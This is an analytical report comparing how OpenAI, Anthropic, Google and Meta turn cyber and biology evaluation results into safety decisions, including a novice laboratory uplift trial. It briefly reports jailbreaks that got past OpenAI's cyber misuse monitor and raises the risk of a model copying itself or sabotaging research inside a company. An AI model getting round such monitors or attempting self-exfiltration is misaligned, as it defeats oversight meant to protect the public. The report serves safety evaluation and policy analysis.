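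A precautionary designation can also mislead the public. The full headline of Goldman's Fortune article *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the model "raises unprecedented cybersecurity risks". OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out a certain level of capability. If developers often warn of possible dangers that turn out not to exist, people may take the next warning less seriously.

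Leaving High safeguards off a model that was High could have done far more damage than adding them to a model that was not, since OpenAI's thresholds cover only severe harm. OpenAI can remove an unnecessary filter from a model it hosts. It can also add one after seeing misuse, but that would be too late to protect the first victims.

The right comparison, however, is between the harm with the extra safeguards and the harm without them. OpenAI was already monitoring for misuse and training GPT-5.2-Codex to refuse help with malware, so the designation strengthened existing protections. The new protections also had serious gaps. Testers hired to attack the monitor found six universal jailbreaks, prompts that got past it on all six test requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed another after about ten hours of manual work, which succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests with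 up to 200 attempts at each.

Weak safeguards reduce the benefit of a correct designation. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm assumed in the example above, OpenAI would need about a 9% chance that the model has High capability to justify them, up from 5%. OpenAI argues that a jailbreak alone is not enough for an attacker, because its monitoring can still lead to a warning or a ban. Monitoring helps most against attackers who need to use the model repeatedly, and less against someone who returns under a new identity, a weakness that OpenAI acknowledges.

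On balance, the case for precaution is good as long as the extra safeguards stop a reasonable share of attackers and leave most defenders able to work. It would be stronger if OpenAI had measured how often the monitor interrupts legitimate work in ordinary use. The designation also needs follow-up, because OpenAI used the same "cannot rule out" wording for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and it cannot use tests that every new model passes to determine which models, if any, have crossed the threshold.

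OpenAI was less cautious about its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside the company if it tried to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI wrote that its framework was ambiguously worded and could give the impression that any internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity requires safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

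OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy, but it admitted having no robust tests for this and relying on substitutes. It treated uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason to apply safeguards for outside users, but did not treat similar uncertainty as enough to require them for its own staff. The zero score Irregular reported is some evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but OpenAI's praise for its "improved long-horizon autonomy" on the cyber range suggests otherwise. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate protection if the framework's safeguards were required.

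## Why similar cyber results led developers to different decisions

In February 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex under its High safeguards, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had nearly saturated Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic strengthened its protections against misuse but gave the model no cyber risk level, because its safety policy does not define one. Three months earlier, Google had kept Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level after the model failed at end-to-end attacks, much as Irregular reported for GPT-5.3-Codex.

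All three companies have used some cyber tests written or run by Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs. In *A Frontier Fortnight*, about the models released in late November 2025, Irregular calls tests in which a model exploits a bug at a highlighted spot "no longer sufficient". Irregular sells the scenario tests it recommends instead, but the developers' own results support its point. The companies differed more in their rules for turning scores into decisions than in their outside testers.

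### Anthropic: judgement without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defines capability thresholds for biological and similar weapons and for AI research, but none for cybersecurity. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it was unsure whether a single cyberattack could be catastrophic, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No past attack had reached that scale.

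OpenAI defines severe harm with nearly the same figures as Anthropic, but only OpenAI of the two has a cyber threshold. This may be because Anthropic focuses on the damage from a single incident. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions total direct costs of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year in its discussion of small-scale attacks. A model that made such attacks much more common could do catastrophic damage in total, even if no single attack was large enough to qualify as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to count help spread across many novice attackers.

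The Forum's comparison of company thresholds lists the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as Anthropic's cyber threshold, but Anthropic's cards state that the policy sets no cyber threshold at any level. Both can be right if the policy describes the capability without requiring safeguards for it. The cards' version matters more for a release decision because it means no cyber score could oblige Anthropic to do anything.

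In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's biology threshold. But it judged that the model had no catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. The ASL-3 label on later Claude models is weak evidence about their cyber risk, since Anthropic designed those safeguards mainly for biology.

The cyber scores rose quickly over the next nine months. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts.

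| Type of challenge | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 16 of 18 |
| Taking control of remote software | 5 of 9 | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Small networks | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 31 of 58 (53%) | 45 of 49 (92%) |

The challenge sets changed between the two cards, so part of the rise may come from the choice of challenges. For example, the two models solved the same number of remote software challenges, but the later set was smaller.

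Anthropic published much less about whole attacks. It tested Opus 4 on three cyber ranges of 25 to 50 machines each, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and called them its most realistic test of autonomous operations. The model acted through a specialised attack program that supplied some of the expertise. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three ranges, but gave no scores. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), written with Pattern Labs, adds that Opus 4 had become much better at changing its approach when something failed.

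In the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic still named such ranges among its key indicators of catastrophic risk but reported no results from them. In its short justification for Opus 4.5, Anthropic cited the first time a Claude model had solved a network challenge without assistance, but it had made the same claim for Opus 4 six months earlier. The sentence may be left over from the older card, but it was part of the published case that Opus 4.5 was not catastrophically risky.

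The small network challenges, in which the model has to explore a network and exploit flaws on several machines, are the closest Opus 4.6 has to an end-to-end result. Anthropic considered any success on them significant because they resemble a real operation. But it rated them easy or medium, and roughly estimated that such challenges take an expert at most four hours. Anthropic's more serious threat model involves a poorly resourced state operating like one of the world's best hacking groups, which is a far larger task. Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on component tests, but no published test matched the scale of that threat.

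Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6's cyber capabilities had meaningfully improved and might be useful to both attackers and defenders, although the model had failed many of the hardest tasks. It did not repeat the conclusion it had reached about the two earlier models. It added probes that detect misuse faster and said it might block malicious traffic in real time, which it expected to hinder some legitimate research.

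Anthropic based its decision only partly on the scores. It also relied on its own red-teaming and on knowledge of real attacks, including a partly AI-automated espionage campaign that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. Such an attack provides evidence that neither type of test can, because it shows that skilled people can already use a model for part of an operation, even if the model would fail to complete it alone. Google's end-to-end test for Gemini 3 Pro gave no credit for that kind of help.

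Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the model's system card, that if a model passes every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. OpenAI takes the first option in its canary rule. Anthropic took the second for cybersecurity and added safeguards while it looked for harder tests.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, published on *LessWrong*, objects more specifically that Anthropic's cyber governance is "discretionary rather than threshold-triggered". That description is accurate. Discretion worked well for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic could respond to real attacks without waiting for a model to reach a particular score. But it would also let Anthropic weaken the safeguards later without breaking any commitment.

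In the card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Anthropic still listed its cyber tests separately from those its scaling policy required. By July, it had filled part of the gap in end-to-end testing with cyber range results from the UK AI Security Institute, which it included in the card for Claude Opus 5.

### Meta: comparison with models already available

Meta's framework defines its thresholds by outcomes. The first cyber outcome, Cyber 1, is the automated end-to-end compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies this framework to Code World Model (CWM), a fairly small model for writing code and reasoning about it. The report is dated May 2026, but the Frontier Model Forum had already cited it in February, and Meta compared CWM with open models from 2025. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what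 the best models could do in May 2026.

| Model | Cybench challenges solved, of 40 | Practice machines taken over, of 10 | Average share of steps completed on those machines | Exploit tasks solved, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 10 | 0 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 0 | 54.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10 | 0 | 53.7% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 0 | 41.9% | 2 |

Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with 15 minutes per attempt. The practice machines come from Hack The Box, a training site for penetration testers. Meta told the models what kinds of vulnerability each machine had and which steps to take. If a model failed a step, Meta gave it the output of that step and let it try the next one. No model took over a machine even with this help.

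Some of these tests are longer than a typical CTF. A practice machine takes several steps to break into, and Meta calls its exploit tasks "end-to-end" because most of them finish with the model running its own code on a remote system. But one machine is a small part of the corporate network in Cyber 1. Meta lists as a limitation that it did not test CWM in a full corporate-style environment with realistic security controls and defenders who respond.

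The missing test matters little for CWM, because a model that cannot take over a single machine even when given the answers to the steps it fails is very unlikely to take over a defended network. The missing test would matter much more for a model that did well on the component tests.

Meta did not fine-tune CWM for hacking, which is a more serious limitation because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals and improve its skills. Meta assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to study such fine-tuning in future. It also gave the models only basic tools, which may have lowered their scores.

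Meta asked whether releasing CWM would add to the risk from open models that people could already download, so it did not need to show that CWM was incapable. CWM scored about as well as its peers or worse. Meta therefore rated the risk "moderate" and released the weights.

The comparison has a practical advantage over a claim that the model can't do something, because the ranking could still be right if the time limit or the basic tools lowered every model's score by a similar amount. It is also relevant to an open release, since an attacker who can already get an equally capable model gains little from a second one. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends that component tests show whether a model does significantly better than other available resources.

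But the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each scored 10% higher than the last, and nobody considered a 10% gain meaningful, the tenth would score about 2.6 times as high as the original baseline. Meta's small test sets would make such gains hard to notice, since one Cybench challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points and one exploit task more than eight. The rule would also let a company release a dangerous model once another company had released an equally dangerous one.

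### The four rules side by side

| Developer and model | Threshold | Component result | End-to-end result | Rule | Decision | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | 11 of 12 hard challenges | 0 of 13 full attacks | A model that fails whole attacks is below the threshold | Below the critical level, above the alert threshold | Request filters and refusal training |
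| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Automates operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Passed CTFs and CVE-Bench | 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's range; none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks | If the model passes all three of OpenAI's benchmarks, High cannot be ruled out | High, as a precaution | Refusal training, monitoring, rerouting of risky requests and identity checks |
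| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | No formal cyber threshold | 40 of 44 challenges | 5 of 5 small networks; no range result published | Staff judge all the evidence case by case | No cyber designation | Misuse probes, with the option to block traffic |
| Meta, CWM | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network | 10 of 40 Cybench challenges; 1 of 12 exploit tasks | 0 of 10 single machines; no corporate network tested | Compare with open models already available | "Moderate" risk, weights released | No control by Meta over downloaded copies |

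Only Google and OpenAI had both strong component scores and a zero on multi-stage attacks. Both companies also keep a model below the threshold if it fails the company's own end-to-end test. Gemini 3 Pro failed Google's test and GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's, so the companies could follow similar rules and reach opposite decisions.

The choice of test explains much of the difference. OpenAI's range has few defences and lenient scoring, and neither company published results for its model on the other's test. If Gemini 3 Pro could have passed most of OpenAI's range, its score of zero on Google's test mainly reflects that Google's test is harder.

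The companies also have different defaults when the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI had committed to applying safeguards once a model passed all three benchmarks, whereas Google had published no pass mark for its 13 attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance does not settle which approach is better. The Forum recommends that developers use the cumulative evidence from several tests to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a single test is unlikely to show this clearly. All four companies used several tests, so each could claim to have followed this advice. But the Forum also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough, and its guidance gives no weights for results that conflict. Words such as "significant" in the thresholds leave further room for judgement.

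Company staff make that judgement in every case. At Anthropic, a separate internal team reviews the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the safety level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, notes that Google's revised framework does not identify who can block a release or explain what happens when internal teams disagree. Such disagreement is most likely when component and end-to-end tests conflict.

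### One invented result under each rule

Suppose a new model solves 38 of 40 hard component challenges but completes none of ten full network attacks. Each developer would need more than these two numbers to reach a decision.

| Rule | What else the developer needs to know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | Whether its experts accept the ten attacks as a fair test of the threshold | If they do, the model is below the critical level, probably with safeguards on because of the component score |
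| OpenAI's | Whether the ten attacks are on its own range | If they are, the model is below High. If an outside tester ran them and the model passed all three of OpenAI's benchmarks, it gets the High safeguards |
| Anthropic's, as of Opus 4.6 | What its staff saw in their own testing and in real attacks | No designation, but stronger monitoring if the staff think the model would help attackers |
| Meta's | How the best open models score on the same tests | Release if they also score about 38 and 0. If they score far lower on the components, Meta loses its argument that the model adds no risk |

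Suppose the model completes three of the ten attacks. Google might decide differently, but outsiders could not predict its decision without a pass mark. OpenAI's decision would change only if the attacks were on its own range and three successes were enough to pass. Meta could no longer call the model equal to its peers if no open model had completed any of them. Anthropic might strengthen its monitoring further, but its policy would not require it to.

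If the model instead solves only 10 of the 40 component challenges and none of the attacks, the rules mostly lead to similar decisions. Google and OpenAI would place it below their thresholds, Anthropic would probably judge it as it judged Opus 4, and Meta could release it as long as other open models were about as capable. The choice of rule matters most when a model passes component tests but fails end-to-end tests.

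### What the labels changed in practice

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 all had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, although only GPT-5.3-Codex had a cyber designation. Strong component results contributed to all three developers' decisions, and Google and OpenAI kept their safeguards on even though their models scored zero on end-to-end attack tests.

The designation mainly changed what each company had to do about its safeguards. OpenAI added identity checks and published tests of its monitor, while Google avoided a formal safety case and Anthropic could change its cyber safeguards as it saw fit.

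Meta's decision had a greater practical effect because Meta cannot recall the weights or filter requests to copies that people run themselves. An open release therefore depends more on the capability assessment than a hosted one does. CWM's low scores made the release easier to defend, but a stronger open model would need the corporate-network test that Meta left out.

Developers' common use of safeguards is part of a wider change in how they argue that their models are safe. Until the spring of 2025, they mostly claimed that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most capable models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. From then on, their case for safety in biology depended on blocking misuse of their services and preventing theft of the model weights. OpenAI made a similar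 change in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

This approach makes some disagreements between tests less urgent, since a company can protect a model without first deciding whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. Anthropic has used the idea in AI research too. Its policy requires a report on sabotage risks only above a certain threshold, but it committed to writing one for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said it did not want its compliance to depend on difficult, subjective capability assessments.

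The argument then depends on good evidence about the safeguards, and developers have published very different amounts of it. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described how their biology filters worked and gave some evidence of how well the filters resisted attack, while Google DeepMind published almost nothing on either point. If a thief copied the weights and ran the model elsewhere, the filters would no longer protect anyone, and public safety would again depend on the limits of the model's abilities.

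Developers also still claim that their models lack the capabilities that define the next threshold up. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex while treating the model as below Critical. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Irregular's zero result is much better evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this than that it was below High. The result is weaker evidence about the other route to Critical, which is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

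## Biology: strong answers about laboratory work, weak results in the laboratory

Component tests in biology are mostly questions, and the closest thing to an end-to-end test is a trial in which people do the laboratory work. By 2025, the best models answered practical virology questions better than nearly all expert virologists. Yet in a large laboratory trial that year, novices who could use such models completed the main tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

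### What the virology questions measure

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is one of the most widely used component tests. It asks how to troubleshoot virology experiments, often with an image to interpret. *Virology Capabilities Test*, the paper that introduced it, describes 322 questions based on contributions from dozens of virologists with doctorates. The questions cover practical knowledge, including knowledge usually gained by working in a laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each on questions from that expert's field.

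The experts' score looks low partly because of how answers are graded. In the hardest version of the test, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 22% of the time. At 85% per statement, the score rises to 44%. A model can therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each judgement.

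Models have moved further ahead since then. In one set of pre-release tests, SecureBio found that the model outperformed every expert in the comparison. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes OpenAI's June 2026 model as highly capable on all of the organization's biology benchmarks, with record scores on several. Google, however, found no statistically significant change on the virology test between Gemini 3 Pro and earlier Gemini models.

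Percentages from different reports are hard to compare because developers use different versions of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses only the 107 questions without images from a 279-question version, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also states that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not whether a model could carry out biological misuse end to end.

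In May 2025, Anthropic called the virology test saturated because even its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had beaten the experts. A month later, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, called it the only one of the three most common biology benchmarks that was not largely saturated. Both descriptions make sense because models still had plenty of room to score higher, so the test could rank them, but no leading model scored low enough for its developer to use the result as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

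### Novices at a computer

A model's own score does not show whether a novice could get the same answers out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tests this directly, using biology tasks done at a computer. Novices with only the internet got about 5% right, and novices who also had language models got over 17%. The study describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

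The gain was largest on a coding task, where the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The only test without a gain covered long-form virology work, where novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. Novices could evidently get good answers from a model when the task was short or involved writing code, but these scores do not show whether such answers help someone working in a laboratory.

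### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The study had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

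The five tasks represented the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, fewer than almost everyone had expected.

| Completion of the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
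|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

With only nine completions in total, the difference between the groups means very little. One more success in the model group would have made the rates practically equal, and two more would have put that group ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the low success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

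The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This estimate is a better guide than the nine completions, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and the estimate assumes that other tasks would resemble these five.

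If models made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The estimated improvement for the three core tasks together is only 1.32 times, so the gains did not multiply in this trial. Two likely reasons are that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks and that models gave no advantage in finishing the DNA assembly.

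The model group also made more partial progress, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These steps are not independent evidence, because a group that starts more often will usually stay ahead at later steps. Members of the model group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner. In that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference.

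### Why good answers did not produce more successes

The trial only partly supports the explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult for that reason, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that watching someone do the work teaches some things better than text does.

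Much of the trouble came from DNA assembly, a task that depended heavily on information. Participants needed a model to analyse sequences and recommend the right materials, and the models often made mistakes. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. Claude Opus 4, which participants could use throughout the trial, had matched or beaten the human baseline on multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences and cloning. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing one, and a novice may not notice when the model's answer is wrong.

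Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate what untrained users get from a model, and that their trial may understate what better-trained users could get. All participants had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have been enough to improve results.

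The trial was also not fully end-to-end. The organisers separated the stages, simplified some of them, and supplied the laboratory and materials that someone working alone would have to obtain. This made the tasks easier than a real project. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks. The result could therefore be too high or too low.

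The models date from mid-2025. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models including o3, all without the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available after more than two thirds of the sessions were over. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, especially since a better model could correct the wrong answers about DNA.

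### Claude Opus 4: precaution on mixed evidence

In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic had to judge Claude Opus 4 against its threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Most of its tests were what Anthropic calls "rule-out" evaluations, which are meant to show that a model is below a threshold.

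| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Long virology tasks done on a computer | Below 0.50 rules the threshold out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 and 0.72, using five attempts |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| General laboratory questions | Human level on all four sets | Three of four |
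| DNA synthesis screening | Meets both requirements for at least one pathogen | Never met both |

Experts who questioned the model at length judged that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic counted a small trial graded on written plans as another reason for concern, because the result was close to its limit.

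The screening test shows how a model can pass the parts of a task and fail the whole. Companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. In SecureBio's test, a model must produce designs that would both work and escape such checks, for any of ten pathogens. Every model Anthropic tested could meet one requirement or the other, but none met both in any trial. If the two requirements were unrelated, a model that met each in half its attempts would meet both in a quarter of them. If meeting one makes the other harder, the model might never meet both, and separate scores would not show this. Anthropic did not publish success rates for each requirement, so outsiders cannot tell which case applied.

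The result on the long virology tasks is harder to reconcile with the decision. On one of the two tasks, Opus 4 scored above 0.80, the line that was supposed to show that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the scores increased its concern, but it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, scored 0.55 and 0.635, between the rule-out and rule-in lines on both tasks, and Anthropic left it at the lower safety level. Anthropic evidently gave other evidence more weight than the published lines, which is reasonable if the long tasks tested only planning and design, but it means that a score above 0.80 could not really settle whether a model had crossed the threshold.

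Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* also gives a practical reason for acting early, which was to develop and test the safeguards before the company needed them. It adds that Anthropic might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The safeguards include filters aimed at extended, multi-step help with a weapon, and more than a hundred security controls to prevent theft of the model weights.

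The decision holds up reasonably well against the later trial. A likely improvement of about 1.4 times at each task doesn't prove that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice, but the trial could not rule out a much larger effect. When a threshold involves mass casualties, that uncertainty is enough to justify filtering a narrow range of requests. Anthropic never claimed that the model had clearly crossed the threshold, and the trial weakens any such claim.

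### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: from "cannot rule out" to "not met"

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) similarly reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that Google could not rule out the critical level. The evidence was mainly expert judgement. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios, then estimated how much more likely an attacker with few resources would be to succeed with the model's help. They estimated substantial uplift in some stages compared with searching the web.

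However, Deep Think did not consistently help with all the bottleneck steps, and outside testers found errors that only an expert would notice. The same testers had concluded that earlier Gemini models could not turn their knowledge into complete, error-free protocols. Google released Deep Think with filters, monitoring and an internal safety case, and called for further study.

Three months later, in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It did not publish the analysis. It had also changed its definition of that level. In August, a model reached it if it could significantly assist an attacker with few resources, "resulting in a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". By November, a model reached it if its uplift to attackers with low to medium resources would cause additional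 expected harm at severe scale. Google does not say which definition it used for its final conclusion about Deep Think.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than its predecessors on general laboratory questions and about the same on virology, but under the new framework Google placed it below even the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. Its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time, and outside testers found that it sometimes hindered people with little training more than it helped them. Google also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it gave no figures.

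Google may well have been right about both models. Hong and colleagues' trial is consistent with Google's view that good answers give novices limited practical help. But if a developer first says it cannot rule something out and later says it can, it should show what new evidence changed its verdict, particularly if it rewrote the threshold in between. Google kept its biology safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, so the change had less practical effect than it might have.

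### Do the tests measure the risk?

In 2024, Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the laboratory trial, criticised the use of component tests as evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI had just released o1-preview after judging that the model could not meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it relied on three sets of questions. Righetti argued that a set of questions can show that a model is unable to help only if answering them is clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and the model clearly fails. In his view, none of the three sets met both conditions.

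| What the questions covered | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in laboratory protocols | Probably | No. It scored 81%, and experts with the internet scored about 79% |
| Obscure practical knowledge about pathogens | Possibly | Unclear. It scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score |
| Multi-step cloning problems | No | It scored 39%, between random guessing (20%) and experts (60%) |

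The model was well behind the experts only on the cloning problems, but Righetti thought these were harder than some of the work a novice would need help with. OpenAI also had not given the model the specialised software that human experts use. A later US government test included such tools and found no clear improvement. This weakens the objection about software, but it doesn't show that better tools would not help.

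OpenAI's conclusion was still probably right. Hong and colleagues gave novices newer models than o1-preview and found at most a modest benefit. Their finding doesn't make OpenAI's argument sound, because the test scores available in 2024 would have been much the same if o1-preview had been good at helping novices with laboratory work.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, asked more broadly whether developers' biology tests measure the risk at all. They reviewed eight companies and estimated that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They argued that a low score on these benchmarks is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the real work. They rated the virology test above the others because it covers practical troubleshooting,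 whereas one of the other tests mostly resembles a science quiz.

Ho and Berg's second complaint was that companies describe most of their other tests too briefly for outsiders to tell what the tests measure. They accept that publishing some details could help attackers, but note that companies also leave out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. Developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, since finding them brings extra safety work, and readers have to take the published results on trust.

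The sceptics' third point is that making a biological weapon takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, and that the developers' tests capture neither. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) partly answers this with a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory work. Those with Claude did no better than those with the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that manual skill may be less of an obstacle than many suppose. The pilot is weak evidence because it was small and used simple protocols, but the high success rate for cell culture in the larger trial also suggests that manual skill may be less of a barrier. Neither study tested whether a novice could obtain a laboratory.

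Ho and Berg nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. They thought the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable an amateur, but made the possibility too plausible to rule out. Weak tests therefore support precaution but not confident claims in either direction. Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to help but doubted they would settle the question, because a trial can be too short or easier than the real task. Both limitations apply to Hong and colleagues' trial.

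### Known weapons and novel weapons

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons from help with novel ones. It had already set a separate, higher threshold in the Claude Opus 4 card for substantial help to state programmes, for example with designing novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons with catastrophic potential. This is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which would normally require rare expertise.

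The summary reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because it saved even experts substantial time. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Treating the model this way lets Anthropic apply the safeguards without proving that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. For known weapons, disagreement between component and end-to-end tests therefore affects the decision less than it did in 2025.

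The same disagreement now matters more for CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 was below that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the system card. Anthropic added that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Whether this is compatible with staying below CB-2 depends on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to the policy, reports that the old description focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new bar looks higher. A model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers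 could meet the old description without meeting the new one.

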